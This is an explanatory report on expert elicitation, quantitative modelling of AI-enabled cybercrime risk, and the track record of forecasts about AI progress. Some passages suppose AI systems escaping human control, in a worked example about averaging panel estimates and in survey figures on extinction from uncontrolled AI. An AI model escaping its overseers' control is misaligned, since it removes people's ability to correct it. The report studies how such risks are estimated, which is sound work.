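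Some experts are better than others at judging probabilities. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were only noise by shuffling the answers within each of 49 panels 1,000 times, so that each artificial expert received a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If skill did not matter, the experts' average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled versions in only two or three panels. It did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate, however, that in about a fifth of panels the differences could be random.

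This evidence has two limits. First, Cooke co-wrote much of it, and other researchers' software has produced conflicting results. Eggstaff and colleagues' separate analysis of 62 mostly older studies also found that performance weights usually did better, but Colson and Cooke later corrected minor errors in the code. Second, the tests set weights using some seed questions and check them on others. Hardly any study shows how well the weights work on the questions the organisers wanted answered, because the organisers seldom learn the answers.

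### The gain from asking for ranges

Organisers who cannot find seed questions can still get much of the benefit by averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result. Cooke and colleagues compared this method with two others for producing a single best estimate. The crudest, averaging the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.46 times that of the equal-weight method and 1.65 times that of the same procedure with performance weights. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12%, and even that may be an overestimate, because the comparison did not hold back any questions for testing.

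A study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows why averaging experts' medians can fail. It asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. A few very high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200.

Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges is worse still. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert considers likely. Combining the full distributions would spread the probability across both ranges. In the 33 studies, ranges averaged this way failed the 5% calibration test 18 times.

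### Does discussion improve the estimates?

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming et al., 2018) is the best test of IDEA's second round. Participants predicted measurements on and around Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water turbidity and the density of coral-eating starfish. Answers to 13 of the 14 questions could later be checked. Seventy-six people took part in the first round and 58 completed the second. Participants worked in eight groups and discussed their reasons by email for ten days.

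Hemming and colleagues scored error on a scale where 0 is perfect and the worst possible result on a question is about 0.31. In the first round, before discussion, the median individual scored 0.042 and the median group average scored 0.032. After discussion, the median group scored 0.027, so about two-thirds of the total improvement came from averaging alone. Discussion also improved the groups' 80% ranges, which contained the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, a gain equivalent to one more question out of 13.

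These gains are small, and discussion may not have caused all of them. The organisers clarified two ambiguous questions between rounds. No comparison group revised its answers without talking, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Six groups became more accurate and two became less so. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research on Delphi in which sharing information made forecasts more accurate, which fits the reef result. IDEA's groups also averaged the ends of their ranges, a practice that Cooke and colleagues criticise, though it did little visible harm here.

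The average estimate of all 58 people was about as accurate as that of a typical group of five to nine. Hemming and colleagues found that years of experience and self-rated knowledge did not predict accuracy, and that the most accurate people were not among those whom colleagues had recommended. According to the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Mark Burgman likewise point out that highly regarded experts routinely judge no better than novices. A government that selects a panel by reputation should therefore not assume that its members estimate probabilities well.

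SHELF has no comparable test. O'Hagan concedes that nobody can say which protocol is most accurate, because a proper experiment would need many real experts, randomly assigned to protocols, on many questions whose answers later become known. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports a lack of empirical evidence for almost every choice of method, including those it recommends.

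### Would these results hold for AI risk?

Cooke's model depends on good seed questions, which are hard to write even in established fields. In *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of an oyster parasite, the organisers wrote 15 seed questions with two international specialists, who then could not join the panel because they knew the answers. The study still had 18 experts. A panel on AI and biological weapons would have fewer people to choose from, so losing two would do more harm.

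Seed questions about AI exist. A panel on cyberattacks could predict how many tasks a new model will solve in a test with results due next month, or how many incidents a national agency will record next quarter. But experts who work for a developer may already know the test result, and skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting damage. The shuffling test showed that some experts are consistently better across one set of seed questions, but it did not show that they are also better on other kinds of questions.

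Few people know both AI and the field in which it could do harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to estimate the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and found this shortage serious enough to try language models as estimators. The shortage is also a reason to prefer IDEA or SHELF, which include discussion, to a protocol without it. A virologist may not know what current models can do, and an AI evaluator may not know which laboratory step usually defeats beginners. They could correct each other's mistakes in conversation, but averaging their separate guesses would combine those mistakes. The organisers could still include a few seed questions, which IDEA allows, to spot badly overconfident members without using the answers to set precise weights.

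Rare catastrophes are a harder problem, because Cooke's score is no better than the Brier score at separating experts who disagree about them. Its outermost bins start at the 5th and 95th percentiles, so it doesn't measure how well an expert judges a one-in-1,000 outcome. Forecasting tournaments have the same problem because they score questions that resolve soon.

An absence of disasters sets an upper limit on the risk, as Murray and colleagues note for biological weapons, but the limit is loose. If nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack for 20 years, a constant yearly probability of up to about 14% is still compatible with that record at the usual 5% threshold. The limit is looser still if AI has recently made the attack easier, because most of those years came before the change.

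### When not to use elicitation

Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, thinks the use of expert elicitation should be limited. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) sets out when the method is sensible, and Morgan's talk gives the main conditions.

Elicitation is justified when a decision has to be made before the research can be finished, not as a cheap substitute for that research. Many AI decisions meet this condition, but not all. If a laboratory trial could show within six months whether a model helps novices, a government that can wait that long should pay for the trial.

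Accurate elicitation also requires people who can predict the thing in question. Some people know a great deal about a subject but predict it no better than anyone else, and Morgan suspects this is most common where individual and social behaviour determines the outcome. For AI and biological weapons, a virologist can reasonably judge whether a novice with good instructions could complete a certain laboratory step. The number of people who will try to build such a weapon in the next five years depends on motives and opportunities, and probably no one can predict it well. A panel could estimate the novice's chance of completing the step and present the number of people who try as an assumption that officials can vary.

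Standard elicitation procedures assume that an expert's knowledge fits a single probability distribution. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* uses decision theory to argue that it may not. A panel member who thinks the chance is somewhere between 1% and 30%, and has no view about where, should be able to say so.

Morgan also advises against combining experts' estimates in most cases, which goes against all four protocols. If experts have very different theories of how the world works, the average may not represent anyone's view. Suppose four panelists put the chance of a loss of control over AI this decade at 0.1% because they think current methods cannot produce systems that could escape control, and four put it at 20% because they think the methods can. The average is about 10%, a figure that all eight reject. An official would learn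 more from both estimates, the reasons for them, and what evidence would show which group is right.

Elicitation also works best when someone challenges the experts. Morgan usually takes along a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature systematically and has no reputation to defend. When an expert's answer conflicts with a published result, the colleague mentions it. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the study and changes the answer. More often, the expert explains why the study is unreliable, for example because of how the researchers calibrated an instrument. In AI, where results go out of date within months and many never appear in journals, any of the four protocols could add this step with little effort.

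## Can elicited estimates be built into a model of AI risk?

An elicitation panel answers one narrow question at a time, but an official deciding whether to restrict an AI system wants to know how much harm to expect in total. In quantitative risk modelling, analysts try to estimate that total by splitting a risk into factors, asking experts about each one and multiplying the answers. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, described a version for AI in two December 2025 papers. One, by Murray and colleagues, explains the method, which uses the IDEA protocol to question the experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

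Under their own safety frameworks, AI developers mostly decide when to add safeguards by testing whether a model can do something dangerous. Murray and colleagues object that nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it. They want to estimate that a system with a given test score will probably cause more than a given amount of damage a year, an amount a regulator could compare with a legal limit.

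### How the model works

The analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The cyber study's categories allow 560 combinations, and the team kept nine. For each scenario, the expected annual loss is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. An attack has to get through several stages, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If there are five stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attempt succeeds 33% of the time.

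The analysts then estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, using incident reports and data from police and security companies, and a specialist reviews the figures. To test this review, Murray and colleagues sent one specialist 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, who might not have noticed smaller errors.

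Next, the analysts match each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty. They ask the experts what value the factor would take if a given task were the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve. About five tasks per factor are enough to draw a rough curve. When a developer releases a new system, the analysts can read its effect off the curve without reconvening the panel. This is the method's main advantage, because evidence in this field goes out of date so quickly.

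Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so if an expert is pessimistic about every factor, the run combines all of those pessimistic estimates. The output is a distribution of possible annual losses.

### How uncertainty compounds

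Suppose an expert gives these invented estimates for one kind of attack:

| Factor | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 333 to 3,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $20,000 to $500,000 |

The middle estimates multiply to $10 million a year, the three low values to $0.33 million and the three high values to $300 million. The range from $0.33 million to $300 million is too wide if the expert's errors are independent, because all three values would rarely be extreme in the same direction. The low and high values differ from the middle ones by factors of 3, 2 and 5. If each estimate also follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is exp(√(ln²3 + ln²2 + ln²5)), or 7.9, which gives the annual loss a 90% range of $1.3 million to $79 million. The top of that range is 63 times the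 bottom, compared with 25 times for damage, the least certain of the three estimates.

The errors in an expert's estimates may not be independent. If AI turns out to be more useful to criminals than the expert thinks, there will probably be more attempts and more of them will succeed. The table shows how much this matters.

| Correlation between the errors | 90% range for the annual loss | Average annual loss |
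|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $1.3 million to $79 million | $22 million |
| 0.5 | $0.6 million to $167 million | $43 million |
| 1 (all move together) | $0.33 million to $300 million | $85 million |

The median loss is $10 million in every row, and the expert's statements about the individual factors are the same. But the average loss almost quadruples from the top row to the bottom, because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. A limit on expected harm applies to this average, so the result depends on a correlation that nobody asked the expert about.

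Consistent errors also compound. If an expert overstates the probability of each of six stages by a tenth (giving 55% instead of 50%, for example), the estimated chance of a successful attack will be 77% too high.

### Nine experts and 50 estimates

For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine, a group they call a convenience sample. These experts gave estimates for only one of the study's nine scenarios, in which criminals steal and lock a small or medium-sized company's data and demand a ransom. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

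The ransomware scenario has ten factors, and the experts estimated each at five levels of AI capability, for 50 estimates per round. Under IDEA, each estimate takes four numbers, so each expert had to produce about 400 numbers over two rounds, along with written reasons. This workload may have affected the quality of the answers. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer for a factor at all five levels.

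Between the rounds, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) led an online discussion. Some experts expected AI to bring in new criminals, while others replied that money and reputation are bigger barriers to entering the ransomware business than technical skill. They also disagreed about whether existing groups would attack more often, since more attacks could attract attention. The chance that the victim pays was among the most disputed factors, because many doubted that skill at hacking tests is evidence of skill at negotiation.

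Murray and colleagues summarise these arguments but publish no figures on how far the estimates moved in the second round. Readers can't tell whether the discussion brought the experts closer together, let alone whether it made them more accurate. In the Great Barrier Reef test of IDEA, discussion made the experts slightly more accurate.

They also do not report a typical width for the experts' ranges. They did check whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people who know their colleagues disagree arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some experts apparently stayed confident even when they were outliers. This does not measure calibration, since the group's average could itself be wrong.

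The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Their estimates of probabilities varied less, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 1. The average simulated loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. A minority of high estimates can pull an average up this far, and a few very high answers also raised the average in the salmonella study.

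### What the results imply

With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose further for a hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, which suggests that a policy aimed at only one factor, such as the chance that an attack succeeds, would miss much of the increase.

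In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, estimated losses fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also found that the estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average. Suppose the baseline is a 90% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $100 million, an average of $10.9 million. An estimator who replaces this with a flat $2 million has doubled the usual loss but cut the average by more than four-fifths. At least part of the apparent drop in losses may therefore come from how the estimators expressed uncertainty.

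The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They argue that publishing them is still useful because experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is hard with a word like "significant". This is a fair defence, and the dispute over ransom payments is an example of such a disagreement.

### Does a test score predict harm?

The link from benchmark to harm is the weakest part of the method. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of their factors, so the curves are based entirely on expert opinion. They used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Neither covers the persuasion and negotiation that some attacks involve. The experts' estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. This could be because BountyBench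 is more relevant or because the chosen tasks cover a wider range of difficulty, and Murray and colleagues could not tell which.

Even placing a real system on the curve takes guesswork. The best system on BountyBench that the team knew of had solved five tasks, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. AI systems often fail easy tasks and pass hard ones, so a single difficulty ranking describes them badly.

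In a discussion of the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader guessed that asking experts directly about the final outcome would work better than modelling, especially when the experts know more about a system than its test scores. According to the reply, relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and some experts had found a task irrelevant to the step they had to estimate. An experiment could settle the question by having half of a panel estimate next year's reported ransomware losses directly and the other half estimate the model's factors.

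Murray and colleagues point out that when a problem is split into small pieces, each expert may imagine a different way for the attack to unfold, and the combined estimate may describe no attack that could actually happen. Using fewer factors would make this less likely but would show less about where the risk comes from.

### Factors that interact

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Its co-authors include Murray and other SaferAI researchers, so many of the objections to the method come from people who developed it. One objection is that most current models assume their factors are uncorrelated, though AI skills tend to improve together. A model with five factors has ten pairs that could be correlated, and a model with ten factors has 45.

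The cyber model handles some of this because the experts estimate each stage assuming the attacker passed the one before, and every estimate depends on the same measure of AI capability. But the team left out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable has probabilities that depend on its causes, can include such links, but they need many estimates. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes requires a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes, and experts already struggled with 50 estimates.

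The models are also static. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted use of AI and that defenders do not respond, which makes the estimated losses too high if safeguards work or companies improve their security. But the estimates are also too low in other ways, because the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime and the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, leaving out rare disasters that cost a thousand times more. Participants in the workshop thought many current models effectively give lower bounds on risk. That would make the models useful for finding the largest known dangers but poor evidence that a system is safe.

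### Can anyone check the output?

Parts of such a model can be tested, in principle. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures don't change, Murray and colleagues would count this as strong evidence against it. They predict that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware groups will each carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock data, which security companies should be able to observe.

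The available data make such checks difficult. Criminals do not publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Harm also fluctuates for reasons unrelated to AI. According to figures that Murray and colleagues collected for their baseline, the average payment per US attack to LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, fell from about $53,000 between 2020 and 2023 to about $30,000 in 2024, the year police disrupted the group, and $5,000 in 2025. A tenfold fall in the average payment could easily hide a doubling in another factor.

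Testing single factors is more practical. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of the others. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing trial results with the model's estimates before adding the results to the model, and Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before trials are run. That would be the best test available, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) warns that trial results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt. A state's best hackers will not volunteer for a trial, and a trial with novices cannot validate an estimate for them.

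Analysts can also vary each input to see how much the output changes. This shows which estimates matter most, but a model whose output barely changes can still be wrong.

### The comparison with nuclear safety

Supporters of quantitative AI risk modelling often cite nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by breaking it into smaller failures. Suppose a reactor overheats only if two cooling pumps fail, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood that disables both, the risk is about 100 times higher. Nuclear engineers therefore face the same problem of correlated factors as AI risk modellers.

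Nuclear risk modellers have better data. They can test a pump thousands of times and record failures at many reactors over decades, and a pump does not change its behaviour to defeat the operator. They also know most of the ways a reactor can fail, which Jackson and colleagues note is not true of general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. Nuclear models also use expert judgment to fill gaps, and Lorenz and Fritz cite a 1990 Nuclear Regulatory Commission study as an example of formal elicitation. But the cyber model relies on expert judgment for every link between AI capability and harm.

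Good data also allow regulators to enforce numerical limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that limits on AI misuse should likewise rest on expected harm, and applies SaferAI's method to cyberattacks and biological weapons. For biological weapons, it concludes that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical floor.

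### Proposed repairs

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different structures instead of perfecting one. Agreement among the models should raise confidence, while disagreement shows which assumption matters. Weather forecasters use several models successfully, but they can give more weight to those that have predicted well in the past. AI risk models have no such record, and those that rely on the same benchmarks and experts may agree only because they share the same mistakes.

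An easier fix is to keep a public list of each model's assumptions, with the evidence for each one. New evidence, such as a more capable AI system or an unfamiliar type of attack, would trigger a review of the assumptions it affects, which would suit AI better than a fixed yearly update. The workshop's participants also wanted the organisations that audit the models to be separate from those that build them. Some argued that developers should have to supply a basic risk model, which outside evaluators could challenge with their own information.

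The workshop also suggested judging a model by its purpose, because two models can disagree about the size of a loss and still rank countermeasures in the same order. The three-factor example multiplies its factors, so a measure that halves the number of attempts halves the annual loss, whether damage per success is $20,000 or $500,000. An official can therefore tell that it beats a measure that cuts damage per success by a fifth without knowing the total loss. The ranking fails only if the factors interact, for example if criminals who can make fewer attempts switch to richer victims. An official using such a model should ask the experts about that possibility first.

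## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Risk models and elicitation panels both depend on expert opinion about AI. The most direct way to test that opinion is to compare past forecasts with what happened. Most of the AI forecasts that can be checked this way are about test scores and similar quantities that change within a few years, and very few are about harm.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

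The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related dangers. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

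The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, but not on questions about 2100. For the 2100 questions, they paid participants who correctly predicted what the other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. This rewards knowledge of the other forecasters, so a person can score well even when the whole group is wrong. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

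The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from all causes, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite months of debate and payments for good arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their view when their forecasts won't soon be proved wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

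The format may also have been to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, participants described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, written threads instead of conversation, and feedback that took more than a week. One of them wanted calls to discuss the disagreements. An experiment with live discussion could show which explanation is right.

The experts may not represent their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). The 3% therefore comes from a self-selected group that had probably thought about AI catastrophe before the tournament.

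### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

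The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which fits the evidence for averaging from the intelligence and elicitation experiments. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, and the median did not beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

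AI was different. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
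| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities each group gave them yields about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But faster improvement in language models probably caused all four. In that case, the probability each group gave the least likely result is a better guide, and the ratio is about 4 to 1 (8.6% against 2.3%).

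The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts apparently expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Officials therefore cannot assume that experts always underestimate technological progress.

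### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who expected rapid progress made better forecasts of AI benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

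| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
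| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, which SaferAI also used to link AI capability to cybercrime. Epoch AI thinks some forecasters ignored the existing trend and others expected developers to avoid publishing alarming scores.

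The forecasters did worse on questions other than benchmarks. Revenue was almost double their forecast, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many of them assumed would have produced a forecast of at most about $19.2 billion, which was still too low. Public concern about technology, by contrast, rose much less than they expected.

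The survey also asked about OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many had argued that models would not invent truly new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was correct, but they had overlooked that a model can also be rated high for giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. This is one of the few resolved forecasts that bear on risk, but a single event with a 30% forecast is weak evidence about forecasters' accuracy, and the rating records a company's judgment of its own product, not harm to anyone.

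Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate, so one year of results could not show whose long-range view was better.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest continuing record of AI forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The organisers chose 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They survey these experts roughly every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public, and ask for numerical forecasts and the reasons for them.

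The experts disagree widely. When LEAP lets forecasters state their uncertainty, 49% of the total variance comes from uncertainty within each expert's forecast and 51% from disagreement between experts. The spread (standard deviation) is the square root of the variance, so a typical expert's own uncertainty covers only about 70% of the panel's spread (√0.49 = 0.7). A minister who consults one expert will therefore see too narrow a range, and that range may be centred in the wrong place.

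So far the institute has reported results for individual LEAP questions but no overall accuracy score. In these early results, experts underestimated AI progress, as forecasters did in the 2022 tournament. Late in 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test is coarse, however. A reader pointed out that it had 15 hard problems at the time, so 33% meant five solved, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

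In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts also gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Since the strongest agents were often finishing day-long tasks by December, AI may reach that level years earlier than they expected.

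Superforecasters expected AI to beat their accuracy on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, and experts expected it by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a probable tie by July 2026, just short of that milestone.

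These early results exaggerate the error somewhat, because a forecast date that is too late can be proven wrong as soon as the event happens, as with LiveCodeBench Pro, while one that is too early can't be proven wrong until the date has passed. The first questions to resolve will therefore include more surprises from fast progress than from slow progress. This bias cannot explain the whole pattern, because the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey also scored questions with fixed dates, and most of the clear misses on AI capability there were also underestimates.

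### A forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous mathematical problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of these problems. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six open problems, was completed with AI.

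The first two medians are close to what the historical rate alone would give. One solution in 25 years, treated as a constant rate, gives about a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Several forecasters who gave low probabilities cited this record, and others argued that the problems needed deep new concepts that current AI could not supply. The optimists pointed to AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and to a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, which later turned out to be Navier–Stokes.

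A single outcome cannot refute a 10% forecast, and the official answer may come late. Clay's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, and many low forecasters gave this as a reason why 2027 and even 2030 were nearly impossible. Some of them were therefore partly forecasting how quickly a prize committee would act, so their low numbers are weaker evidence of a mistake about AI than they appear. A policymaker who read only the median could not have known this.

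The spread of the experts' forecasts was more informative. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. A reader who saw both figures would have known that well-informed people considered an early solution quite possible.

### How the experts changed their minds

The LEAP survey that asked about task length also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one point. The superforecasters started lower and raised their average more, as they should have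 given their errors in the tournament.

The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all their non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert's middle estimate of when they will agree is 2050.

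The median date of 2050 is easy to misquote because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. Combined with the median 80% chance that it does, the date implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The range is also wide. If AGI arrives this century, the forecast implies a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

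### Surveys of AI researchers

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and published the last round as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median year for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

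A shift of 13 years in a single year suggests that the estimates were not well founded. The 2022 survey closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many researchers probably revised their views afterwards. The sample may also be skewed, since only about 17% of the researchers invited in 2022 replied, and those with strong views on AI's future may have been more willing to answer.

The wording of the question changed the answers even more than the passage of time did. Grace and colleagues asked some of the 2023 respondents when all occupations would become fully automatable, instead of when machines could do every task. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for the task question, although occupations consist of tasks and both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by employers.

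The answers about extinction also conflict. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different group was asked about such an outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine, much as Mandel's students gave higher totals when they forecast attacks by each terrorist group separately.

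The public's estimates are even more sensitive to how a question is asked. In a poll connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. One of the institute's researchers thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, because the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the organisers did not test it.

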